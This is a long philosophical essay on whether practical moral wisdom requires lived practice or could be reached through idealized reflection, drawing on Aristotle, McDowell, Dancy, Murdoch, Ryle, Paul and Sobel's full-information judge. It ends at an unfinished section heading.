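Aristotle did not think that virtue was simply a craft. He notes that in a craft a deliberate error is less bad than an unintended one, whereas in virtue and practical wisdom it is worse. A carpenter who cuts a crooked joint to show an apprentice what goes wrong is a better carpenter than one who can't cut it straight, but humiliating a colleague on purpose does not make someone kinder than a person who does it through clumsiness.

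Stichter replies with a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. A person can be good at tennis without being a good tennis player, because a good player also cares about the game and does not give up halfway through a match. Similarly, if a brilliant surgeon operated half-heartedly, we would call her a bad doctor. *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* extends this idea, arguing that being virtuous is more like filling a skilled role well than like having a skill. The reply preserves the analogy by adding commitment to it, which raises the question of whether practice supplies the commitment too. Stichter argues that people rarely become expert at anything without caring about it, but the half-hearted surgeon has had all the practice she needs and still doesn't care enough.

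A second difference matters more for theories of idealized reflection. A chess player's aim comes with the game, but a person of practical wisdom has to judge which aims are worth having and how they fit together in a good life. Stichter admits that this part of practical wisdom may not fit the model of a skill, even if people gain it through experience. According to Tanaka's *On Virtues and Skills* (2024), Annas and Stichter agree that virtue requires practical wisdom and that practical wisdom is not a skill. The skill accounts thus give good reasons to think that practice teaches people to be patient or to notice distress, but much weaker reasons to think that it teaches them what is worth wanting. Railton's adviser and Ord and MacAskill's long reflection are supposed to answer the question of what is worth wanting.

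### When feedback is poor

Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, and Klein, who had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition succeeds, expected to disagree. But they concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have an adequate chance to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler similarly say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience makes people experts only when it gives them immediate and accurate feedback.

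Many professions fail this test. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and astronomers, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and people who select staff. Several occupations in the second group consist largely of judging people. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians sorted patients into two diagnostic groups from personality tests, and a researcher built a simple formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians were inconsistent. These clinicians seem to have known more than they used. A thinker who never made errors would use all of that knowledge, but someone would still have had to acquire it first.

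Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who was often sure that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out, and their illness seemed to prove him right.

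Similar cases are common in moral life. A manager who believes his staff are lazy watches them constantly, they stop doing anything he does not check, and he concludes that he was right. A doctor who gives false hope sees the patient's relief that afternoon, but may never meet the family who found months later that the patient had put nothing in order. A salesman who talks an elderly couple into a bad investment gets a bonus and congratulations from colleagues who share in it. People not yet born give no feedback to those whose decisions affect them. The person has little reason to feel unsure in any of these cases. Kahneman recalls having a strong sense that he understood each candidate he assessed for officer training in the Israeli army, even after the results showed that his predictions were almost worthless.

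Faster feedback would not solve all of this, because people disagree about what counts as success. The Dreyfuses say that success in ethics means doing what accepted experts do and approve of. They admit that this is circular but deny that it is viciously so. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers, most of whom believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what a moral expert is. A slave-owner whose neighbours admired his firm and courteous management of his household had prompt, consistent feedback from the people his society regarded as wise, who would have included Aristotle, a defender of slavery.

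### Practice that makes people worse

Aristotle saw that practice produces vice as readily as virtue. Playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players, and he says that nobody would need a teacher otherwise. Some people become brave and others become cowards by acting in the face of danger and getting used to fear or confidence. Habit shapes feeling and perception whether a person is becoming virtuous or vicious. A prison officer who shouts at inmates every day may come to find it satisfying, and after some years may no longer notice that anyone is frightened.

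It is less clear that vice is a skill. Stichter observes that lying well takes skill, but being a coward does not obviously take any. In *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, Annas (2015) says that the skill model does not seem to fit the way people acquire a vice. Part of the reason, as Stichter reports it, is that people don't seem to set out to cultivate vices as they set out to become good at something. That would let Annas keep the drive to aspire as a mark of virtue. But the prison officer became callous just by continuing to go to work, without needing to aim at it.

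This doesn't refute premise 2, since practice could be necessary without being enough. But it does undermine the more tempting claim that we should trust people because they are experienced. It also means that informed reflection has an obvious use in telling good practice from bad.

### Correction by others

Defenders of practice can answer that learners seldom have to rely on chance feedback. Aristotle's lyre-player has a teacher. Other people can see what the learner misses, and they may have no stake in her mistake. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from someone else. A friend can tell you that it is raining, or he can point at the window so you see for yourself. They argue that in moral matters the second way improves a person's motives, while the first may only get her to do the right thing on that occasion.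 They worry that people who defer to moral advice from AI systems would lose their own moral skills through disuse. A supervisor who asks a trainee what the patient's husband was doing during the conversation corrects her in the second way, and next time she may look at him without being asked.

Institutions can supply correction where ordinary work does not. Aristotle expected legislators to make citizens good by forming their habits, and he thought success at this separates a good constitution from a bad one. The oncologists who watched recordings of their own consultations learned things that years of seeing patients had not taught them. But people who profit from a wrong can also run an institution, as they do at the salesman's firm, and it then teaches the wrong lessons more efficiently. The people who correct others therefore need correction too, and they can't all have learned their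 standards from one another.

Medicine is the most promising case because so much of its feedback is good. The neonatal nurses learned from blood tests whether they had been right. Yet Shanteau put nurses and physicians on both of his lists because they showed expertise in some tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A nurse who learns to recognize an infection gets no comparable result about whether she should have woken the parents sooner. She can ask them, and their answer is useful, but grief and gratitude will affect it. Medicine therefore shows that practice can train moral perception where people make the effort to collect feedback, though even then the training is uneven.

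### One ability or several

Uneven training raises the question of whether practical wisdom is a single thing. Annas calls virtue a global skill, the skill of living one's life well. Stichter repeats the philosopher Daniel Jacobson's objection that the skill model drew its plausibility from narrower virtues such as courage and kindness. A person can find out fairly soon whether she was kind and work on it, but nobody gets timely feedback on a whole life. Narvaez goes furthest in the other direction, dividing moral expertise into 84 skills.

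Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, doubts that even honesty or bravery is a single ability. A soldier may deal well with one kind of physical danger and badly with another, and we could predict little from either about how he would cope with cancer. Adams cites what he describes as the largest study ever done of moral education, which tested children in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages ten to fourteen) and found very little correlation between honesty in one type of situation and honesty in another. He suggests that lying, stealing and cheating in a test are wrong for different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions and habits to avoid each. An Aristotelian can answer that most children have not yet become honest and that a few adults might be honest throughout. Even so, the result suggests that moral learning in one kind of situation may carry over poorly to others,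 at least in the young.

The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson and the psychologist Blaine Fowers defend a more unified view, in which practical wisdom is an overarching ability with four functions: noticing what a situation calls for, settling conflicts between virtues, keeping in mind what a good life involves, and bringing emotions into line with judgement. The philosopher Christian Miller and the psychologist Daniel Lapsley doubt that psychologists need a single ability to explain all of these. Noticing distress might be part of kindness itself, for instance, and staying calm might come from a general capacity for self-control that wrongdoers also have.

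Measurement alone may not settle this dispute. If people who score well on a test of one function also score well on tests of the others, the common cause might be practical wisdom, but it might also be verbal ability or a wish to look good. Aristotle also identified wisdom partly by what people do and enjoy doing, which they may misreport on a written test. Narvaez, Tracy Gleason and Christyan Mitchell compared how children, young people and adults understood moral and prudential themes. Stichter takes their results to support the view that moral motivation develops before practical wisdom. This view fits Aristotle's idea that good habits come first, though understanding a theme is not the same as acting on it.

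Whether practical wisdom is one ability or several affects how much the evidence for premise 2 shows. If it is one ability, showing that people need practice for any essential part of it shows that they need practice to have it at all. If it is several, each ability needs separate evidence that it requires practice. Someone might learn through reflection to settle conflicts between virtues, but still need years of work on a hospital ward to notice when such a conflict arises.

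## Whether good judgement can be written down as principles

If someone could write down moral judgement as researchers wrote down the neonatal nurses' cues, the argument for practice would be much weaker. A person with no experience could read the principles, and a thinker with unlimited time who made no errors could work them out alone. People might still need practice to carry out their decisions, but it would teach them nothing about what to decide.

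A true principle makes moral knowledge codifiable only if inexperienced people can apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people choose. "Buy low and sell high" may explain what success on the stock market is, but advice to spread her money around would help a new investor more.

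An ideal thinker complicates this, because someone who knew every future price could make a fortune with the first rule alone. Similarly, if the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, as many utilitarians believe, a thinker who knew all the consequences could find it without trained judgement about what matters. The case for practice therefore challenges theories of idealized reflection only if it includes the stronger claim that nobody could state even the standard of right action in terms such a thinker could apply mechanically.

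### McDowell's argument

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, defends something close to this stronger claim. His argument runs roughly as follows.

(a) A virtuous person reliably recognizes what situations require of her, and this recognition is a kind of knowledge.

(b) If her knowledge were codifiable, her verdicts would follow from universal principles together with the facts of each case.

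(c) Whatever principles anyone wrote down, applying them mechanically would sometimes give a verdict that she could see was wrong.

(d) She can be consistent without such principles, because following any rule, even in arithmetic, depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

(e) So what she knows is a sensitivity to situations that no set of rules captures.

McDowell supports (a) with the example of kindness. A lioness defends her cubs from instinct, but a kind person acts kindly because the situation calls for it, so she must be aware that it does. She may think of the act only as the thing to do, without having the word "kind" in mind. She must also be sensitive to more than other people's feelings. For example, a teacher who wants to spare a weak student's feelings by raising his mark has to see that this would be unfair to the rest of the class. McDowell concludes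 that the virtues are all one sensitivity. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence Adams cites about children's honesty, although McDowell is describing full virtue, which few children have.

An obvious objection to (a) is that two people could see the same thing and only one of them act on it, so virtue must involve more than seeing. McDowell follows Aristotle in replying that a contrary desire clouds the view of the person who fails to act. When a brave person sees that she must stay, the danger doesn't strike her as a reason to leave at all, so she doesn't weigh it against her duty. If McDowell is right, a defender of idealized reflection can't easily say that the thinker sees perfectly and lacks only the motivation that practice would give him, because anyone who lacks the motivation also sees less well.

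The argument depends mostly on (c), and McDowell gives surprisingly little support for it. He thinks it should be plain to an unprejudiced eye, and he cites Aristotle's remark that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. The Dreyfuses' example of a child whose first two maxims about lying both fail illustrates the idea, but it doesn't show that the twentieth maxim would fail. A utilitarian could also say that when her principle conflicts with a virtuous person's verdict, the verdict is wrong. McDowell suspects that people believe something like utilitarianism must be right partly because they can't bear to be without a decision procedure, but even if he is right about that, it doesn't show that their belief is false.

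Step (d) comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagines someone learning to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. The learner does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing what he did before. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out, and he could misunderstand any further instruction in the same way. We are still confident that people won't do this. McDowell, drawing on the philosopher Stanley Cavell, traces this confidence to the interests, feelings and sense of similarity that people share. McDowell wants to remove the prejudice that a judgement can be rational only if there is a formula behind it, not to cast doubt on arithmetic. When two people have argued for an hour about whether a remark was cruel and one finally says "But don't you see?", she may still be asking the other to see something that is there.

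This rebuts the view that uncodifiable judgement must be arbitrary, but it gives no reason to think that moral judgement is uncodifiable. Adding two also depends on shared human responses, yet it is about as codifiable as anything can be. McDowell notes that mathematics, unlike ethics, has no hard cases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if Kant's supreme moral principle turned out to be no worse off than a basic rule of logic, Kantians would not need to worry.

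McDowell's account of what the sensitivity does is more persuasive than his case against rules. Someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend who is in trouble. Many facts could have moved her, including how much she had looked forward to the party and perhaps a promise to the host. She is distinctive because the friend's trouble stands out to her. McDowell doubts that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation.

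### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy gives a different reason for doubting that principles could capture good judgement. He holds that a feature which counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, a view he calls holism about reasons. He therefore rejects even the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 claim that certain features always count in the same direction. On Ross's view, the fact that an act would show gratitude always counts in its favour, though something more important may outweigh it.

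In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it. If a dying patient has been joking with her doctor all week and the room has become unbearably solemn, it may be a strong reason. If she has just asked whether she will live to see her daughter's wedding, the fact that a reply would be funny counts against it. Dancy distinguishes the reason itself from the surrounding facts that allow it to be a reason, prevent it from being one, or make it stronger or weaker. On his view, the patient's mood determines whether the joke's being funny is a reason to make it, but the mood is not a further reason.

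Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply that a reason can count differently in different cases and still follow a rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant arguably accepted something like holism. On his principle, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are morally permissible, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if reasons vary as he says, any principle that fit them all would be a cosmic accident. But whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is, and holism alone does not settle that.

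McKeever and Ridge also use the skill of experienced people to argue against Dancy. Someone who judges well in new situations must be responding to some pattern, and they think this requires a limited number of considerations that other facts strengthen or cancel in regular ways. She may not know what the pattern is, just as native speakers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. Critics reply that real practical wisdom is less consistent than this and may fail in a situation that is new enough, so we don't need a complete set of principles to explain it.

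Other generalists accept principles with explicit gaps. Richard Holton takes "lying is wrong" to mean that an act is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little take it to mean that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which would exclude games where bluffing is part of the fun. Ross's basic duties form another modest code.

These proposals seem to offer a middle position between the two sides, but a beginner would still struggle to use them. She has to know when conditions are normal, or which duty matters more when gratitude conflicts with honesty. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles to settle such conflicts. Generalists may therefore be right that moral principles exist and that people should use them, but premise 1 still stands because using them well takes further ability.

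Principles also make it harder for people to favour themselves. A doctor who has made a mistake can easily persuade himself that this particular patient would rather not hear about it. If he decided years ago always to disclose his errors, and told his colleagues so, he will find that excuse harder to believe. Dancy recommends that he instead look again, as hard as he can, at the reasons in front of him and ask whether he would excuse anyone else. Generalists find this unrealistic because the doctor's self-interest affects the second look as much as the first. Particularists such as David McNaughton worry about the opposite fault of forcing every case into a familiar category. Developers face a similar trade-off when they choose between giving an AI system rules and explaining values to it.

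Research in other fields favours rules more often than particularists might expect. Much of the work the encyclopedia cites finds that rules outperform expert judgement, as the simple formulas outperformed the 29 clinicians. But those comparisons need a correct answer to score against, and there is no agreed answer to whether a patient should hear the truth tonight or tomorrow.

### Uncodifiable does not mean learned by practice

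Whether people can state what they know is a separate question from how they learned it. Even if McDowell and Dancy are right that no set of principles captures moral judgement, it doesn't follow that people can acquire it only through practice. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not write a description that would let a stranger do it. We learned the face by looking at it, without first having to act or make mistakes. Conversely, the nurses learned much from practice that researchers could then write down.

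Premise 2 follows from uncodifiability only if thinking can produce nothing beyond what principles can express. McDowell gives reasons to reject this assumption. He says that a skilful description of a case can bring someone to see it differently, even though the description proves nothing. In his account of moral teaching, a teacher tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks about why, and the pupil can then go on to new cases unaided. This does not require the pupil to have acted badly and faced the consequences. However, McDowell admits that his paper hardly discusses how people acquire virtue.

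McDowell does think such teaching works only against a background of common human nature and a shared way of life. This could be a problem for an ideal observer who has never lived among people. But a shared upbringing is not the same as practice, and he allows in a note that someone can grasp a way of thinking from outside if it is similar enough to their own.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch, a philosopher who influenced McDowell, described a person whose moral perception improves without any new action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, brusque, too familiar and tiresomely juvenile, but never shows it. Murdoch then supposes that D moves abroad or dies, so M can no longer behave well or badly towards her. M begins to suspect that she herself is snobbish and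 jealous, and makes herself think about D again. Over time, she comes to see D as "refreshingly simple" and "delightfully youthful". Murdoch asks us to imagine that this new view is accurate.

Murdoch used the case against philosophers who located morality in choices and outward behaviour, because M has been morally active in a way that nobody watching her would have noticed. Murdoch called this activity attention, and described it as "a just and loving gaze" directed at an individual. Attention requires more than accuracy, since a manipulative person may accurately notice other people's weaknesses in order to exploit them.

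By the definition used here, M is reflecting rather than practising, because she does not act in a new situation, D does not respond, and no consequence corrects her. Her reflection is far from ideal, and it looks little like inference, since she learns no new facts about D and derives nothing from a principle. But it resembles practice in being effortful, repeated and gradual. Murdoch believed that such efforts slowly build up what a person values, and that how well we act depends largely on what we have habitually paid attention to.

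If M's change is possible, premise 2 is false in its most sweeping form, because M gets better at seeing what matters about a person without practice. A defender could count attention as a kind of practice, but would then have to give up premise 3. A better reply is that M already has a lot of relevant experience and knowledge. She has raised a son, spent years dealing with people, and met D many times. She also knows what snobbery is and that she is prone to it, perhaps because someone once told her so. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that nobody could first acquire the ability to attend to people justly without some practice, and M is not a counterexample to that. But this weaker premise does little to undermine theories such as Railton's or Rawls's, in which the person who reflects is an adult with past experience.

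The case leaves open how M could tell that she had improved. Murdoch thought that fantasy is stronger than reason, and a sentimental view of a dead woman might feel just as much like an insight. M might find out if D came to stay for a week, though D might be polite, as M always was. M may also never suspect the prejudices she absorbed from her society, a kind of error to which, according to the encyclopedia, Murdoch paid little attention. M looks again because she happens to think of herself as a snob, but if everyone she knew shared her view of D's class, it might seem to her like good sense.

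Murdoch mentions another mother, who seems to have learned to see people justly in a different way. Jamieson, in *Are some mothers compulsively good?*, describes her as the inarticulate, unselfish mother of a large family, who sees each member of the household as an individual while caring for them. Murdoch denies that this woman illuminates goodness, which Jamieson finds perplexing. In her daily work, her children constantly correct her, since a child who needed comfort and got advice will usually make that clear. The two examples suggest that practice may be a common way of learning to see people justly, but not the only one. Both are a philosopher's illustrations, though, so they aren't evidence of how often people manage what M does.

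### Knowing how and knowing that

Even if principles cannot express what a competent person knows, her knowledge might still be knowledge of facts. Gilbert Ryle denied this about skills in general. He argued in his 1945 address *Knowing How and Knowing That* that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Dougherty argues in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that Ryle's interest in the distinction was partly ethical.

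One of Ryle's arguments is that no list of truths would turn a stupid chess player into a clever one. Another concerns a student who understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this as a further premise and still can't see it, and adding more premises doesn't help. Similarly, a medical student might know that frightened people often go quiet, and that this patient has gone quiet, but not realize that she is frightened. A critic could reply that Ryle's student never properly understood the word "if". But then understanding the word involves being able to reason with it, which is close to Ryle's point.

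Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) rejected Ryle's distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that part of the case for their view is linguistic. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a fact that answers a question, and "knows how to swim" seems to have the same structure. On their view, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim.

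This condition seems too easy to satisfy. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and tells me, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." I now know the fact, but I still don't know how to swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about football, where knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score. Stanley and Williamson answer that the learner has to grasp the fact in a practical way, which they call a practical mode of presentation. Watching the swimmer teaches me the fact but doesn't give me this practical grasp of it.

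Critics have found this obscure, and some suspect that it assumes the know-how it was meant to explain. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it does not solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparing a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into steps that the system can already carry out. On her account, anyone who grasps swimming in this way has the ability to swim.

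Even if skill is knowledge of facts, as Stanley and Williamson hold, defenders of idealized reflection cannot infer that an ideal thinker who knows all the facts has every skill. As in the swimming example, he could know all the facts that a swimmer knows and lack the swimmer's practical grasp of them, because full information does not guarantee that grasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people need time and practice to master such a grasp, and that we should not expect them to pass it on by telling. A doctor can tell a student that pausing for longer is a way to let a patient speak, and the student may believe it and still rush to fill the silence.

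Evidence from amnesia suggests that skill can depend on more than remembered facts. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He still relied on facts, because he needed the task explained again before each trial. Tracing a star is also a manual skill, so his improvement is weak evidence about noticing distress.

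For the same reason, the dispute about knowing how is less of a threat to idealized reflection than it first appears. A thinker who only has to say what is good for a patient does not need to hold a silence, but he does have to pick out what matters from everything he knows about her. If doing so takes a skill in Ryle's sense, or a fact grasped in Stanley and Williamson's practical way, more information won't supply it. But neither account shows that practice is the only possible source of that skill, and M seems to have gained some of it by thinking about D.

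## What cannot be known without living it

A thinker who had only read about mothers, marriages and snobbery would have less to draw on than M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example. Some philosophers argue that he would lack knowledge that no book could give him. If they are right, nobody can have full information without first-hand experience, and defenders of theories that require full information must explain how much experience is needed and whether anyone could have that much.

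### Mary and the first child

In 1986, Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about colour, including how light of each wavelength affects the eye and brain. Then she leaves the room, sees something red and, Jackson thinks, learns what it is like to see red. He wanted to show that there are facts beyond the physical ones. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still agree that Mary has gained something, perhaps an ability or a new way of grasping a fact she already knew.

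Jackson's colour example shows nothing about values by itself, but Paul (2015) extends it to them in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. Because Mary doesn't know what red looks like, she doesn't know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, or how intense any fear would be. Even if she knew she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what joy at seeing red is like. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know what value seeing red will have for her.

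Paul has to make her Mary less well informed than Jackson's to reach this conclusion. Jackson's Mary knows all the science, and Paul concedes in a footnote that she might be able to work out which brain states seeing red would cause, and from those which beliefs and desires she would have. She could then know that she would come to love red, though not what loving it feels like. Paul sets this possibility aside because ordinary people making decisions have no such knowledge, which is reasonable for her purposes. But an ideal thinker with full information is in the position of Jackson's Mary, and may be right about how much someone would value an experience he has never had.

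Paul's main example is having a first child. Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position, because nothing she has done tells her what it is like to see and touch her own newborn. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a child does both. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total. A woman who decides by imagining what motherhood would be like for her has no value to put into this calculation, so Paul argues that her choice is not rational, whether she decides for or against.

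Paul's conclusion applies only to choices made on this basis. A woman might instead want a child in order to pass on some of her DNA, and she can know that a child would do that. Paul points out, though, that the experience of having the child could matter far more. The argument also doesn't show that a parent's new values are better than her old ones. She may describe caring less about her career as a discovery, but people also describe their conversion to a cult that way.

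Having an experience is also different from practice. Mary learned what red looks like by looking once, without needing correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how knowing that one is dying changes a person's priorities in a way that she can't explain to someone who is not dying. The experienced doctor doesn't know what this is like any more than the doctor who has only read about it. She has learned a great deal from hundreds of conversations with dying patients, but she was not dying herself. So if she is the better doctor, it is not because she has shared her patients' experience.

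### Sobel's judge

Full-information accounts require someone who can compare all the lives open to a person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable because such a judge has no satisfactory way to learn what she needs to know.

(i) Suppose the judge learns about the lives from reports. Then she cannot evaluate those lives that only experience would reveal to her.

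(ii) If she lives them one after another and remembers each life, her memories of the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, so she doesn't learn what the later ones are like for someone who has lived no other.

(iii) If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences each one properly. But she must recover her memories before she can compare the lives, and there may be no single standpoint to compare them from.

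For example, Ruth could stay on the small island where she was born, or become a diplomat and move to a new country every three years. If her judge lives the diplomat's life first and then the islander's, she finds the same forty neighbours stifling because she remembers evenings in Cairo and Lima. An islander who had never left might find them plenty of company. If the judge starts on the island, every new posting feels like losing home again, whereas someone used to moving might look forward to it. The judge prefers the diplomat's life in one order and the islander's in the other, and she never experiences the second life as Ruth would. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives a simpler example. If every one of a person's possible lives included 1963, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect on the judge only once.

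Amnesia keeps one life from affecting how the next is experienced, as rinsing the mouth does between ice creams. But when Ruth's judge gets her memories back, she remembers being content both on the island and abroad. She also remembers what she believed in each life. As an islander, she thought that people who leave their mothers to grow old alone have failed at something important. As a diplomat, she thought that people who never leave home are mostly afraid. If she now agrees with the islander, she remembers her years abroad with a guilt she didn't feel at the time. If she agrees with the diplomat, she sees her happy years at home as timid. She might come to some third view, but Ruth would not have held it in either life, and it is unclear why it should decide between them.

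An online article by crazy88 and a co-author describes Sobel's related worries. The judge might go mad when the memories return. Having known far better lives, she might also conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, as someone with a severe brain injury might despair when she compares her life with the one she had before. And because a person's outlook changes with age, there may be many ideal judges, one for Ruth at twenty and others for later ages, who give conflicting advice.

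Tiberius (2005), in *Wisdom and Perspective*, gives a reason to think this difficulty extends beyond Sobel's strange set-up. She argues that people learn about some values only by being absorbed in them. A rock climber who could plan her garden and reflect on the meaning of life as she climbed would miss much of what is good about climbing. In Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, a reserved businessman discovers romantic love while terrorists hold him hostage. Tiberius points out that he could not have discovered its value by reflecting, because he did not know he was missing anything.

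People cannot reflect on an activity while they are absorbed in it, but they can do so later. The climber can go home and consider whether to spend another summer climbing. Tiberius thinks that people need this kind of reflection to see whether the things they care about fit into one life, and that it draws on what they learned while they were absorbed. Ordinary people can manage this, but Sobel's judge has the much harder task of doing it for every life a person could lead, including lives that would have given her opposite views about what matters.

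### Whether reports could be enough

The judge could avoid all this if reports were enough. Several critics of Paul think people can know a lot about an experience before they have it. Elizabeth Harman suggests that looking after a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Meena Krishnamurthy suggests that even raising a cat does. Sharadin (2015) thinks Paul's argument about parenthood is mistaken. He points out that having a child usually means having too little sleep and money, and that philosophy graduate students already know what that is like.

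Paul replied to Harman that if caring for a sibling taught someone what parenthood is like, she was transformed then, and having her own child would not be transformative. That is consistent, but it means that whether an experience is transformative depends on who is having it. Parenthood transforms most people, but we can't infer from this that it would teach a particular person anything she couldn't have known otherwise.

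Other critics attribute the problem to limits of imagination. Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining babysitting, so someone with a good enough imagination could work up to it in steps. Nomy Arpaly thinks our imaginations are poor and we trust them too much. For example, few people have considered that a giraffe's coffee would be cold by the time it reached its stomach, though they could work it out. A depressed person's family may be so sure they can imagine depression that they reject what she tells them about it, and their unwillingness to believe her is then a bigger obstacle than their lack of experience.

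Imagination has limits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. It seems least helpful to someone who gains or loses a sense, since nothing in the life of a person blind from birth is much like seeing. Other people's reports may also not be enough for a person to know how she will react. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people say smells like dead rats and that one either loves or despises. Someone who hears this still doesn't know whether she will love it or despise it.

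Sarah Moss uses this last difficulty to defend Paul. Suppose that half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that her own chance is one half. With parenthood, people often can't tell which differences between them matter, so even a lot of testimony may not give someone a probability that applies to her. This is a good defence of Paul's claim about ordinary people, but it doesn't extend to an ideal thinker, who would know every relevant fact about the woman, including whether she would have the epidural.

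An ideal thinker who relies on reports would therefore accurately predict Ruth's reactions and lack only knowledge of what they feel like. In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa argued that this missing knowledge hardly matters. He thought a judge could assess a life perfectly from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it, and he found it hard to see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense".

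One of Campbell's examples fits this view. Jackie thinks her life is a great success, largely because of her marriage, and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. After seeing a film about a woman in the same situation, she calls that woman's life pitiable. A friend could tell Jackie in one sentence the fact that matters most to her, but a judge who experienced her life from the inside would never learn it.

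Tupa's view is harder to accept about pain. A judge who had never felt any could know that people in severe pain beg for it to stop and would give up almost anything to end it. He might use this knowledge to rank pains correctly, but he would be relying on the reactions of people who had felt them, so somebody would still need to have had the experience. Relying on other people's reactions is enough for a theory of what is good for a person, because plenty of people can supply them, but it is less reassuring about lives that nobody has led yet.

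### Settling for less than a perfect ranking

Campbell accepts amnesia but asks less of the judge. His judge enters each life as if in a dream, takes it for the only reality while it lasts, and remembers it clearly afterwards. She then compares the lives in pairs, as often as she likes, judging only which felt better overall. A life scores two points for each win, one for each comparison that is too close to call, and none for each loss.

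Suppose X and Y are too close to call, as are Y and Z, but X clearly feels better than Z. X scores three points, Y two and Z one. The scores produce a ranking even though the judge could not separate X from Y directly. Campbell thinks different judges would agree, because they are only trying to report how good each life felt, which is a fact about that life. We often compare two dinners or two films in a similar way, and trust those comparisons without expecting perfect accuracy.

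Campbell limits his claim to what he calls phenomenal well-being, or how well a life goes from the inside. He recognizes that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that his judge need not recommend it. This limit explains much of his success. Ruth's judge has trouble because the islander and the diplomat disagree about what makes a life worth living, a question Campbell's judge never has to settle. Campbell's judge could find that both lives felt equally good and still not know which one Ruth had more reason to choose.

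Sobel has since become more hopeful. Ben Bramble, reviewing Sobel's 2017 collection *From Valuing to Value*, reports two replies that Sobel now finds tempting. One uses comparisons between pairs of lives without requiring anyone to compare every life with every other. The other does without comparisons. If 74% of Ruth's preferences were satisfied in her life on the island and 70% in her life as a diplomat, the island life would be better for her, and no judge would have to hold both lives in mind. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports a similar approach, on which how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it.

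Bramble doubts that a person's preferences can have such authority when she knows little about the other lives she might have led. A woman whose family never let her go to school may have nearly everything she wants because she has learned to want very little. The theory could account for this by asking what she would want if she knew what she was missing, but then it would again need a judge who can compare lives.

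Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament in which an AI would simulate many versions of Ruth who had developed in different ways, and they would vote on what she should do and trade with one another. No member would need amnesia, because no single judge would have to live every life. But if only experience can reveal what some lives are worth, each member would know only her own, and might misjudge it because she has nothing to compare it with. If most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her mad, members chosen at random might also give her terrible advice.

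They reply in defence that an AI using this method, as in a version of Yudkowsky's proposal, needs only a good enough idea of what Ruth values. A theory that defines what is good for her by the judge's response has less room for error, because if the response is unclear, so is what is good for her. Such a theory could still accept that neither life is better for Ruth, which many people who have faced a similar choice would find believable.

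### Why listen to her?

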